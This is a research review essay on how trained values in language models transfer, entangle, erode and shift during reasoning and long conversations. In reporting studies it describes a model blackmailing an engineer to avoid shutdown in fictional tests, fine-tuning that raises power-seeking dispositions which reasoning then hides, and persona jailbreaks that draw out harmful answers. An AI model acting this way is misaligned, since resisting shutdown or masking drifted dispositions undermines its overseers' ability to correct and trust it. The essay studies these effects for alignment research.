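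Training on one value raised adherence to that value, with an average score of 0.26 to 0.42 depending on the model and method, but it also changed adherence to the other values. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DPO, the average score was 0.33 for the trained value and 0.18 for the others, ignoring whether they rose or fell. The largest loss had a score of −0.79. Sampling error can't explain the changes in the other values, which averaged 10 percentage points, because with about 340 scenarios per value, chance would change adherence by only around 3 points.

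The scenarios limit what these scores can show about a general value, because each one forces a choice between two values and a gain for one is usually a loss for the other. If the judge's scores for the two sides always summed to 1, average adherence over all scenarios would be 0.5 however the model behaved. A model that had become more considerate, honest and careful all at once would then score no better overall than before. The matrix therefore measures how training on one value changes the priorities among the others. It can show a shift in priority between kindness and thrift, but it would miss a change that strengthened both.

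### Predicting which values transfer

Liu and colleagues tested whether the starting model's activations predict these side effects. They made a vector for each value from example answers, using Anthropic's persona vector method, and compared the cosine similarity of each pair of vectors with the generalization score from one value to the other. The rank correlation was about 0.45 for the best activation-based methods. Similarity between text embeddings of the values' written descriptions barely predicted generalization, with a correlation of 0.05.

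Even a perfect predictor of this kind could not reach a correlation of 1, because cosine similarity is the same in both directions, whereas training on honesty may affect considerateness more than the reverse. The researchers estimated a ceiling of about 0.89 by correlating each matrix with a symmetrical version of itself. A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in ranks, so most of what determines transfer is still unexplained.

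The comparison with written descriptions also overstates the benefit of using the model's activations. When Liu and colleagues used the same text-embedding model to embed example answers instead of descriptions, the predictions improved substantially, though activations still did better. Much of the advantage over descriptions therefore comes from representing a value by the behavior it produces. For instance, descriptions of avoiding padding and of explaining one's limitations have little in common, but a model that learns to shorten its answers may well stop mentioning what it doesn't know.

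It is less clear that values affect each other because they share a representation, since the training data could also cause this effect. Many of the public preference pairs were relevant to more than one value, but the researchers assigned each pair to only one. If the preferred answer in a pair is both more honest and more concise, training on that pair for honesty also teaches concision directly. Two values that often occur together in answers would probably have similar vectors too, so vector similarity would predict transfer even if the model represented the values separately.

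The agreement between matrices partly supports this explanation. Models trained by the same method, and hence on the same data, had similar matrices even when they came from different families, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.94. Correlations between DPO and SFT, which used different data, were 0.58 to 0.69, even for the same base model. The pattern of transfer therefore seems to depend more on the method and data than on which of these models is trained. Liu and colleagues already have a score for every preference pair on every value. They could use these scores to calculate how much each dataset trains the model on the other 65 values, then check whether vector similarity still predicts transfer after accounting for that.

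Building value vectors from the actual DPO training pairs instead of generic examples improved predictions only slightly. This counts against the data explanation, because if accidental overlap in the training data caused most of the transfer, vectors made from that data should have had a clearer advantage.

Whatever causes the transfer, the 49 values are only partly separate. Training on one value affects others, but the effects depend on which value is trained, so the rows of the matrix differ. Similarly, the directions for six moral concerns in OLMo were distinct but had positive cosines.

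The entanglement also seems to be a matter of degree, without natural groups. Liu and colleagues sorted 266 values from real conversations with Claude into four clusters, which they named attunement, rigor, stewardship and integrity. They did this once with vectors from a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model and once with vectors from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The two models' similarity patterns had a correlation of 0.82, but their clusters matched poorly, scoring 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the values formed clear groups, two such similar patterns should have produced nearly the same clusters. There may therefore be no point at which kindness and thrift, for example, become one value.

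### Training on six values together

Developers usually train a model on many values at once, so Liu and colleagues also tested combinations. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on each of 64 sets of six values, and defined a set's coherence as the average cosine similarity between its value vectors before training. To test robustness, they inserted a reply that violated one of the trained values into the conversation, followed it with the user message "Tell me more", and checked whether the model went back to following the trained values or continued the violation.

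Models trained on more coherent sets were more robust, with a correlation of 0.43. On two other measures of robustness, the correlations were 0.58 and 0.62. Coherence calculated from written descriptions did not significantly predict robustness on any of the three measures.

This might mean that related values support one another, so that a model tempted away from one is held back by the others. But coherent sets may also just receive a stronger push. Suppose that training on each value shifts activations by one unit along its vector. Six vectors with an average cosine of c add up to a shift of length

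√(6 + 30c),

which is 2.4 when c is 0 and 4.6 when c is 0.5. The model trained on the coherent set would then have moved almost twice as far in one direction, and one inserted reply would do less to reverse it. That would be amplification of what the values already shared. The researchers did adjust for how well each model followed its values before the inserted reply, but two models can follow their values equally well without having learned them equally firmly.

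### What changes inside the model

Liu and colleagues took their value vectors from the models before training on any value, and do not report measuring them again afterwards. They therefore predict transfer but do not observe merging. The 0.45 correlation is compatible with two similar vectors moving closer together during training, moving apart or staying where they were.

They did compare vectors across the eight starting points, which were the four base models and the same models after instruction training that avoided the 66 values. The similarity patterns had an average correlation of 0.84. Each model's patterns before and after the instruction training had correlations of 0.82 to 0.89, so this training left the relations between values largely intact. However, these are rank correlations, which ignore the overall level of similarity. If every cosine had risen by 0.2, all the values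 would have become more alike, but the correlation would still be 1. Detecting merging requires comparing the average cosine before and after training. The 64 models trained on six values would be the natural ones to test, with models trained on unrelated preferences as a control.

Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, compared Gemma-2-27B's representations before and after moral training. The model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Singh trained it by reinforcement learning on the game's payoff plus a moral reward. In one version the moral reward depended on the model's moves, and in another it came from a judge model that graded the model's moral reasoning. A control model received random rewards.

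The comparison used linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let the rows of X be the original model's activations at one layer on a set of prompts, after subtracting their mean, and let Y hold the trained model's activations on the same prompts. Then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖·‖YᵀY‖),

with the Frobenius norm as before. It equals 1 if the prompts have the same arrangement in both models, up to rotation and uniform rescaling. Averaged over 46 layers, it was 0.82 and 0.83 after the two kinds of moral reward and 0.98 after random reward.

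Moral training changed the representations much more than random reward did, but this may have little to do with morality. Random rewards cancel out over time, so they should change a model less than any consistent reward would. The reward for moral moves applied to fewer than 1 in 200 of the model's responses because the model nearly always cooperated anyway, so it was learning almost entirely from the game's payoff. Its representations still changed about as much as those of the model whose reasoning was graded every time. Singh trained another model on the payoff alone but did not include it in the CKA comparison.

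CKA also can't distinguish kindness and thrift rotating towards each other from the two rotating apart, because it falls in both cases. Five sixths of the prompts contained instructions to abandon moral considerations, so much of the drop may reflect a change in how the model represents those instructions.

### Losing a value to later training

A value can also weaken during later training without merging with anything. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) took a Llama 3.1 8B model already trained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. They trained it further on either general helpfulness or coding, then scored its compassion on 30 English questions.

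| | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| **No further training** | 60.2% | 60.2% |
| **Helpfulness** | 35.7% | 15.4% |
| **Coding** | 65.2% | 30.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning for helpfulness eroded compassion, but supervised fine-tuning on coding did not. With reinforcement learning, coding training also halved the compassion score, so the fine-tuning result doesn't show that coding data is harmless in general. The two reinforcement-learning runs are hard to compare because they used different reward models.

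Seawell and colleagues suggest that helpfulness and compassion overlap inside the model, so that training on one interferes with the other, while coding is largely separate. Overlap implies only that training on one value will affect the other. Whether the effect is good or bad depends on which way the training data pushes the model along the shared directions. For example, helpfulness data that ignores animals could reduce compassion. The suggestion is therefore compatible with the results of Liu and colleagues, where overlap tended to make values rise together.

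The study did not measure representations, however, and there are simpler explanations. The helpfulness model also did worse on control questions, scoring 22% compared with 56% before training and 78% after training on coding, so it may have become less capable overall. It may also have learned to answer only what the user asked. When a landowner asked how to manage the wild horses on his pasture, it only recommended culling and fencing and estimated the cost per head, and it scored zero. The coding model also proposed culling but mentioned humane alternatives, and scored 100%. A terse model could lose these points through a change in gating, with its representation of compassion intact but no longer activated by the question. Comparing how strongly a compassion direction activates on the same questions before and after training would help to separate these possibilities.

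Seawell and colleagues also report damage to general moral reasoning, but this result looks unreliable. On the same 67 English scenarios, the coding model scored 25.5 percentage points higher than the helpfulness model in one evaluation and 2.8 points higher in another. The loss of compassion was more consistent. Compassion scores also fell on questions in other languages, from 38.6% to 22.9%, even though the helpfulness data was entirely in English.

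The company's model might become less kind after the refund training because the training weakened the kindness direction, or because refund requests no longer activate it. A drop in kindness therefore would not show that kindness had merged into thrift.

### How far value training reaches

Developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so they need to know how far a value trained in one context carries over to others. Anthropic's experiments suggest that this depends heavily on the kind of example used in training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models in fictional dilemmas where an AI acting on its own can, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the AI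 in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1%.

Training on conversations in which the *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice worked as well as training on that larger set, with about 1/28 of the data. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader audit of misaligned behaviour. In other experiments, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvements from the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

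Advising someone about a copyright dispute has little in common with refusing to blackmail an engineer, so a habit bound to its training context should not have carried over. One explanation is that reasons connect situations that look different, which is roughly what Ngo's account would predict. A model that learns why deception is wrong has a principle that is simpler than a list of forbidden acts and applies more broadly. Another explanation is recruitment, in which training on good advice strengthens an existing representation of a decent character, much as training on bad advice strengthens the toxic persona. Kutasov and colleagues measured only behaviour, which does not distinguish between these explanations.

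Some of their other findings suggest that good values remain bound to a particular character. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the fictional dilemma had a name other than Claude. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. Kutasov and colleagues take this gap to mean that the model is not fully attached to the Claude persona. A value that governs everything Claude does could therefore look completely general in most tests and still have less effect when the model is given another name.

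Earlier training also affects how far a value spreads. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before fine-tuning them. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then end up with different values, depending on the documents. The same examples of behaviour can evidently support more than one general value, as expected from Ngo's argument about underspecified values.

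These effects do not always last. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a similar experiment with documents about aligned and misaligned AIs. The misaligned documents made a model behave worse in situations like those they described, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason at length. In more realistic conversations and agent tasks, which set of documents the model was trained on made little difference.

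In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, since Kutasov and colleagues' most direct training also failed to improve behaviour on the broader audit. They found their most effective data by trying many variants. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, the misalignment rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. Broad transfer seems to be possible, but an ordinary set of good examples is more likely to produce a value that the model applies only in contexts similar to its training.

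## Measurements taken during extended reasoning

So far, researchers have either changed a model's weights or measured its response to a short prompt. Ngo also gives reflection a role in systematization. Many recent models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, so researchers could in principle track changes in a model's values while it reasons about them.

### Temporary and trained-in merging

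Reasoning changes a model's activations but leaves its weights alone. If θ stands for the weights and x₁ to xₜ for the tokens so far, the activation at token t is

hₜ = f(θ, x₁, …, xₜ),

and only the tokens change as the model reasons. Suppose the company's model thinks for several pages about a refund and concludes that kindness and thrift are both ways of looking after people's interests. For the rest of that conversation it can draw on this conclusion, and a single direction might come to guide both its refunds and its bargaining. The next conversation starts from the same weights without the text, so any merging that depended on the text is gone.

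With S as a measure of how far the two values share a representation, one can separate the two kinds of merging:

temporary merging = S(θ, with the reasoning) − S(θ, without it)

trained-in merging = S(θ′, without the reasoning) − S(θ, without it)

Here θ′ denotes the model's weights after training on its own reasoning. Both measurements need a control, such as equally long reasoning about an unrelated topic.

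A conclusion can also outlast a conversation if the model stores it as text. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) reports that stored facts about a user measurably shifted the later reasoning of all four models it tested. In *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of long coding sessions, compacting the session's context did not reliably undo changes in the model's persona. Neither result concerns merging, but if the company's model kept a note that kindness and thrift serve the same end, reading the note could recreate the merged state each time. Deleting the note would remove that influence but would not reverse a change in the weights.

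### Moral frameworks over four steps

In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tested whether models keep to one kind of moral reason as they work through a problem. They gave 1,200 scenarios from three benchmarks to GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B and asked for four steps: identify the moral issue, consider intentions and context, evaluate from multiple perspectives, and reach a judgment. For each step, another model then divided 100 points among five ethical frameworks: Kantian duty, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, contractualism (acting on principles nobody could reasonably reject) and contractarianism (acting on rules that self-interested people would agree to).

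The highest-scoring framework changed in 55.4% to 57.7% of the moves from one step to the next, and 16.4% to 17.8% of traces kept the same one throughout. If each step's leading framework were drawn at random from the five, with equal chances, it would change 80% of the time, and 0.8% of traces would keep the same one. Contractarianism scored low throughout, so equal chances for all five are a poor assumption. With three equally likely frameworks, the figures would be 67% and 3.7%. The models were more consistent than under either random baseline, but the leading framework still changed at least once in most traces.

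Many of the changes may also be slight. At each step, the leading framework's average score was only 24 to 29 points, and an even split would give each framework 20, so a shift of a few points can change which framework leads without much change in the reasoning. Human annotators' scores had an average cosine similarity of 0.859 with the automated ones, but this is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds. A scorer that ignored the text and gave every framework 20 points would have a cosine similarity of 0.82 with a split of 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0.

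If reflection systematized a model's values, its reasons should converge on one framework by the end. The step-three results give a hint of this, since utilitarianism had the highest average score in all three models. But at step four GPT-5 returned to duty and Llama to virtue, and only Qwen still favoured utilitarianism. The researchers acknowledge that the instruction at step three, to "evaluate the situation from multiple perspectives", may itself encourage models to weigh benefits against harms. Moving that instruction to step two would test this. If the utilitarian reasons then appeared at step two instead, the instruction would be responsible.

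In a smaller experiment with six OpenAI models, instructing a model to use a single framework reduced its accuracy under the four-step prompt from 60.8% to 53.4%. This fits Ngo's point that a simpler moral theory is less faithful to the judgments it replaces. But 53.4% is an average over all five frameworks, some of which may suit these scenarios badly, so a well-chosen one might have done better.

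Huang and colleagues also trained linear probes on Llama and Qwen to predict the split of points from the activation at the end of each step. The best probes were at layer 63 in Llama and layer 17 in Qwen, out of 81. Their error was 22.2% and 16.8% lower than that of a baseline that used only the step number. Probes at many other layers in Llama did almost as well. A probe at the end of a step can succeed by detecting what the model has just written about, such as duties or consequences, so these results do not show that the frameworks guide the model's judgment. The researchers did not compare the frameworks' directions with one another or check whether they grew closer between the first and last steps.

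The researchers made a steering vector from the difference between traces that kept one framework and traces that switched. Before steering, traces that kept one framework were slightly more accurate in both models. With steering, this advantage grew from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points in Qwen and disappeared in Llama, going from 1.3 to −0.2. But the steered models ran at lower numerical precision, so steering may not have caused either change.

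There is some evidence that a model's judgment is more stable when its reasoning keeps to one framework. When the researchers argued against a model's conclusion, it changed its position in 88.3% of cases if its reasoning trace had switched frameworks and in 68.3% if the trace had kept to one. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that training on more coherent sets of values made models more robust. But there were only 40 traces, each tested with three kinds of argument, and the reported p-value of 0.015 appears to have been calculated as if the 120 results were independent.

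Four prompted steps are a weak test of long reflection. The prompt sets how long the model thinks and what it does at each stage, and the model cannot go back and revise an earlier step. Most of the scenarios call for everyday moral judgments, which a model can make without deciding how its own values fit together. Even a model with one general value could defend the same decision by appealing to duty, character and consequences in turn, as people often do.

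Reasoning alone can change which values a model expresses. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports shifts in all ten values of Shalom Schwartz's theory, a standard one in psychology, with the largest increases in hedonism and achievement. Openness to change and concern for others were largely unaffected. These shifts could happen whether or not the values share a representation.

### Reasoning that hides the effects of training

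Reasoning can also make a trained change in a model's values disappear from its answers. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 answers to medical questions, varying the share that were subtly harmful. He then asked the model 30 questions, each worded six ways, about whether it would turn down resources, access or autonomy that its task did not require. Drift is how much less often the model gave the aligned answer than a copy trained only on correct advice.

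| Reasoning before the answer | Drift, 75% harmful data | Drift, 100% harmful data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 points | 40 points |
| Up to 256 tokens | 5 points | 20 points |
| Up to 1,024 tokens | 2 points | 16 points |
| Up to 4,096 tokens | 4 points | 17 points |

At 75% harmful data, a few sentences of reasoning hid about four fifths of the drift. That share is uncertain because the same model's drift measured 30 points in an earlier run without reasoning. More reasoning made little further difference, and at 100% harmful data a substantial gap remained however long the model reasoned.

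Kaplan discusses three explanations. The first is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how the model answers when it does not reason. The second is that reasoning may restore the effect of the model's original safety training. The third is a ceiling effect. After 256 tokens of reasoning, even the model trained on correct advice went from 84% aligned answers to 94%, which left less room for a difference. Kaplan points out that a ceiling cannot account for all of a 30-point gap.

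To test whether the content of the reasoning mattered, he replaced it with 256 tokens of repeated dots or of one repeated sentence. With this filler, drift at 75% harmful data was 15 points, compared with 23 with no reasoning and 5 with the model's own reasoning. If the effect of filler is real, which is uncertain, it supports the first explanation for part of the result, because dots contain nothing to deliberate about. Drift was lower still with real reasoning, which suggests that deliberation also matters.

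o3-mini's reasoning sometimes named a bad persona, but only 6 of 349 replies from Kaplan's 75% model contained a misaligned argument followed by an aligned answer. Kaplan's model therefore does not seem to have reasoned its way to a bad conclusion and then concealed it, though Kaplan had validated the classifier used for this check only on answers, not on reasoning.

Kaplan also read the model's activations along directions for seven traits. Along the power-seeking direction, the 75% model had moved 71% of the way from the model trained on correct advice to the one trained entirely on harmful advice. He describes this as a change that reasoning conceals. However, he took the readings with reasoning switched off, so they show that fine-tuning changed the model but not what happens to that change while the model reasons. The readings are also not very specific to harm, because training on correct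 advice alone shifted the power-seeking reading by about twice as much as the harmful content added.

It is therefore unclear whether reasoning integrates the new inclination with the model's older values or only masks it. One could test this by comparing the power-seeking readings of the 75% model and the correct-advice model at the first token of the answer, after different amounts of reasoning. If the readings stayed far apart while the answers became alike, reasoning would be masking a change that was still active. If the readings converged, reasoning would be preventing the inclination from becoming active, which is a form of gating. Repeating the test with dots in place of the reasoning would show whether the gating depends on the content of the reasoning or only on having a reasoning phase.

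Integration needs a further test, because convergence alone could mean that one value had become inactive. Researchers would have to remove a candidate general direction before and after the reasoning, and check whether the model's self-interest and its older values both came to depend on it. They would also need to re-estimate the directions at both points, because Lampinen and colleagues' probes changed meaning during a conversation, and the same could happen during a long chain of thought.

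I think masking or gating is more likely. In over 80% of the runs limited to 256 tokens, the model hit the limit before it finished reasoning, which left little time to work out a general value that covers both inclinations. The effect was also temporary, since the drift was present whenever Kaplan switched the reasoning off.

Kaplan also compared training with exposure by placing 100 harmful medical exchanges in the original model's prompt, written as if the model had given the answers. The model's answers about resources and autonomy hardly changed, whereas fine-tuning on entirely harmful data had shifted them by 12 points under the same full-reasoning setting. This does not establish that context has less influence than training, because the prompt contained only 100 examples and the training set 6,000, and he ran the prompt test only with reasoning on, when drift is hardest to see.

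### Drift over long conversations

A long conversation is another kind of extended context, and *The Assistant Axis* measures how a model's activations move during one. The axis is the difference between a model's average activation as its default assistant and its average activation across a few hundred other roles, such as a bard or a consultant. The researchers had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Activations stayed near the assistant's usual range during coding and writing, but moved well away from it when a user discussed emotional problems, as in therapy, or pressed the model about its own awareness.

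*ContextEcho* complicates the result for coding. It found persona drift in long coding sessions, mainly in the models' tone and how they described themselves, with 17 of 23 models above its threshold. It measured behaviour rather than activations, and its sessions may have been long enough for a small effect to build up.

The model's position on the axis depended mostly on what the user had just said, so the term "drift", which suggests that each turn carries the model a little further, is only partly accurate. The content of the latest user message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. In one conversation, a prompt made Qwen play a broker of insider information, and ordinary requests for explanations gradually brought it back to the assistant's range. That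 looks more like gating by context than like a model reflecting and settling on new values. None of the three models reasoned before answering.

The Assistant Axis affects many kinds of behaviour. When the researchers stopped activations from falling below a typical value along it, harmful responses to persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60% without a loss of capability. However, a model playing an angel and a model playing a demon were about equally far from the assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers, so we can't infer what a model values from how far it has moved along the axis. The drop in harmful responses therefore doesn't show that the model's values had all come to depend on the axis.

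Shifting activations along one axis does not unify value representations. Let w₁ and w₂ be the directions for kindness and thrift, and suppose a conversation adds c·a to every activation, where a is the Assistant Axis. The kindness score changes by c(w₁·a) and the thrift score by c(w₂·a). Both values may weaken together, but the angle between w₁ and w₂ stays the same. The effect of ablating either direction also stays the same if the rest of the network responds linearly.

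The shift can still produce a misleading correlation, as a stronger reaction along a common direction could after the refund training. If a researcher pooled conversations about grief with conversations about code, the scores for kindness and thrift could rise and fall together even though the model's representations of them had not changed. Comparing scores among conversations at a similar position on the axis would be safer.

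Models also settle into characteristic patterns when they talk to one another. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, first between two copies of the same model. The debates started out alike, but each model's final replies fell in a distinct region of a text-embedding space. This also happened when neither copy had a side to defend. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractor-like, by analogy with the states a physical system tends to settle into.

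They then paired different models and measured contraction:

1 − (distance between the two models' final replies) / (distance between their final replies when each debated a copy of itself).

Contraction averaged 23.6% across 17 pairs, so the models usually became more alike, but most of the difference between them remained. Contraction ranged from 68.0% for two small GPT models to slightly below zero for Grok 4.1 paired with Gemini Flash. Influence was often one-sided. For instance, Claude Haiku changed little and led its partners to comment on the conversation itself.

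The models' opinions did not reliably converge as their replies became more similar. Some models moved towards neutrality, some GPT models came to favour the position they had been told to oppose, and Grok remained strongly supportive even as its replies grew more like its partner's. A conversation can therefore settle into a stable style while the disagreement continues. Since Ko and Geiping embedded only the text, such an attractor could reflect tone and habits of argument without any change in how either model represents its values.

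### The missing study of several values

No published study appears to have tracked directions for several values through long reasoning traces, or compared such directions before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) describes a method for tracking which of ten values survive, disappear or emerge between a model's reasoning and its dialogue, but the method labels text and does not measure activations. *From Stories to Features* (2026) measures activations for concepts such as uncertainty throughout Qwen3-8B's reasoning on mathematics and science questions. It finds that uncertainty drops near the end of correct traces but not incorrect ones.

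The closest study that measures several directions at once is *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* by Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026). They made persona vectors for eight problem-solving roles, including a planner, an explorer and a verifier, and measured the activation along each vector at every token to track how strongly each role was present during reasoning. On average, the role that interprets the problem dominated at the beginning, and the role that commits to an answer dominated at the end.

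Researchers could easily replace the eight roles with eight values, but the controls give reason for caution. Curves from random directions predicted whether an answer was correct about as well as curves from the persona vectors. The strongest role matched the text better than a fixed ranking of roles by how common they were in only two of four models. If the curves for kindness and thrift converged during a long trace, researchers would need to show that curves for unrelated concepts did not.

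Two of the study's models derive from the same base model, Qwen2.5-14B. The eight vectors were more alike in the version trained on another model's reasoning (average absolute cosine 0.48, effective dimension 2.83) than in the ordinary instruction-tuned version (0.27 and 3.74). This difference may not reflect merging caused by training on reasoning, because the selected layer was layer 23 in the reasoning-trained model and layer 0 in the other, and directions in such distant layers could easily differ this much without any effect of training. Repeating the measurement at matching layers would take little work. Herrmann and colleagues also note that using one prompt template for every role may have made the vectors more similar.

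The closest evidence on reinforcement learning concerns a single direction. In *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B move through a text maze in which a wind carried it onto a tile worth either plus or minus 15 points. In half the cases, the environment announced this three steps ahead. They found a direction that distinguished good outcomes from bad, then trained the model on mazes with reinforcement learning and repeated their tests.

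Before training, steering along the direction changed the model's moves, but removing it at three layers reduced the difference between the model's responses to good and bad announcements by only 2%. After training, removing it reduced the difference by 19%. The direction's contribution to predicting future reward also rose, from about 3% of the explained variance to 38%. A study of merging needs this kind of before-and-after evidence. But the evidence that the model came to depend more on the direction is weaker than it looks from those percentages. Compared with removing random directions, the effect of removal only about doubled, from 0.010 to 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the confidence intervals overlap. There was also only one such training run.

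The direction remained partly context-bound. Li and colleagues fitted it on cases where the model had advance knowledge of the outcome, then applied it to cases where the model had none. The direction kept only 24% of its above-chance accuracy before reinforcement learning and 40% afterwards, although the environment gave the score in both kinds of case. Reinforcement learning thus seems to have made the model rely more on a general representation of good and bad outcomes, but the direction's reading still depended on how the model had learned of the outcome.

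Testing whether two values merge in a maze experiment requires two kinds of reward. The experiment would reward the model for helping another character in some mazes and for saving points in others, then train it on mazes where the two conflict. Training some models with written reasoning and others without, then testing all of them with reasoning switched off, would show whether reflection causes any lasting merging beyond what the reward produces by itself.
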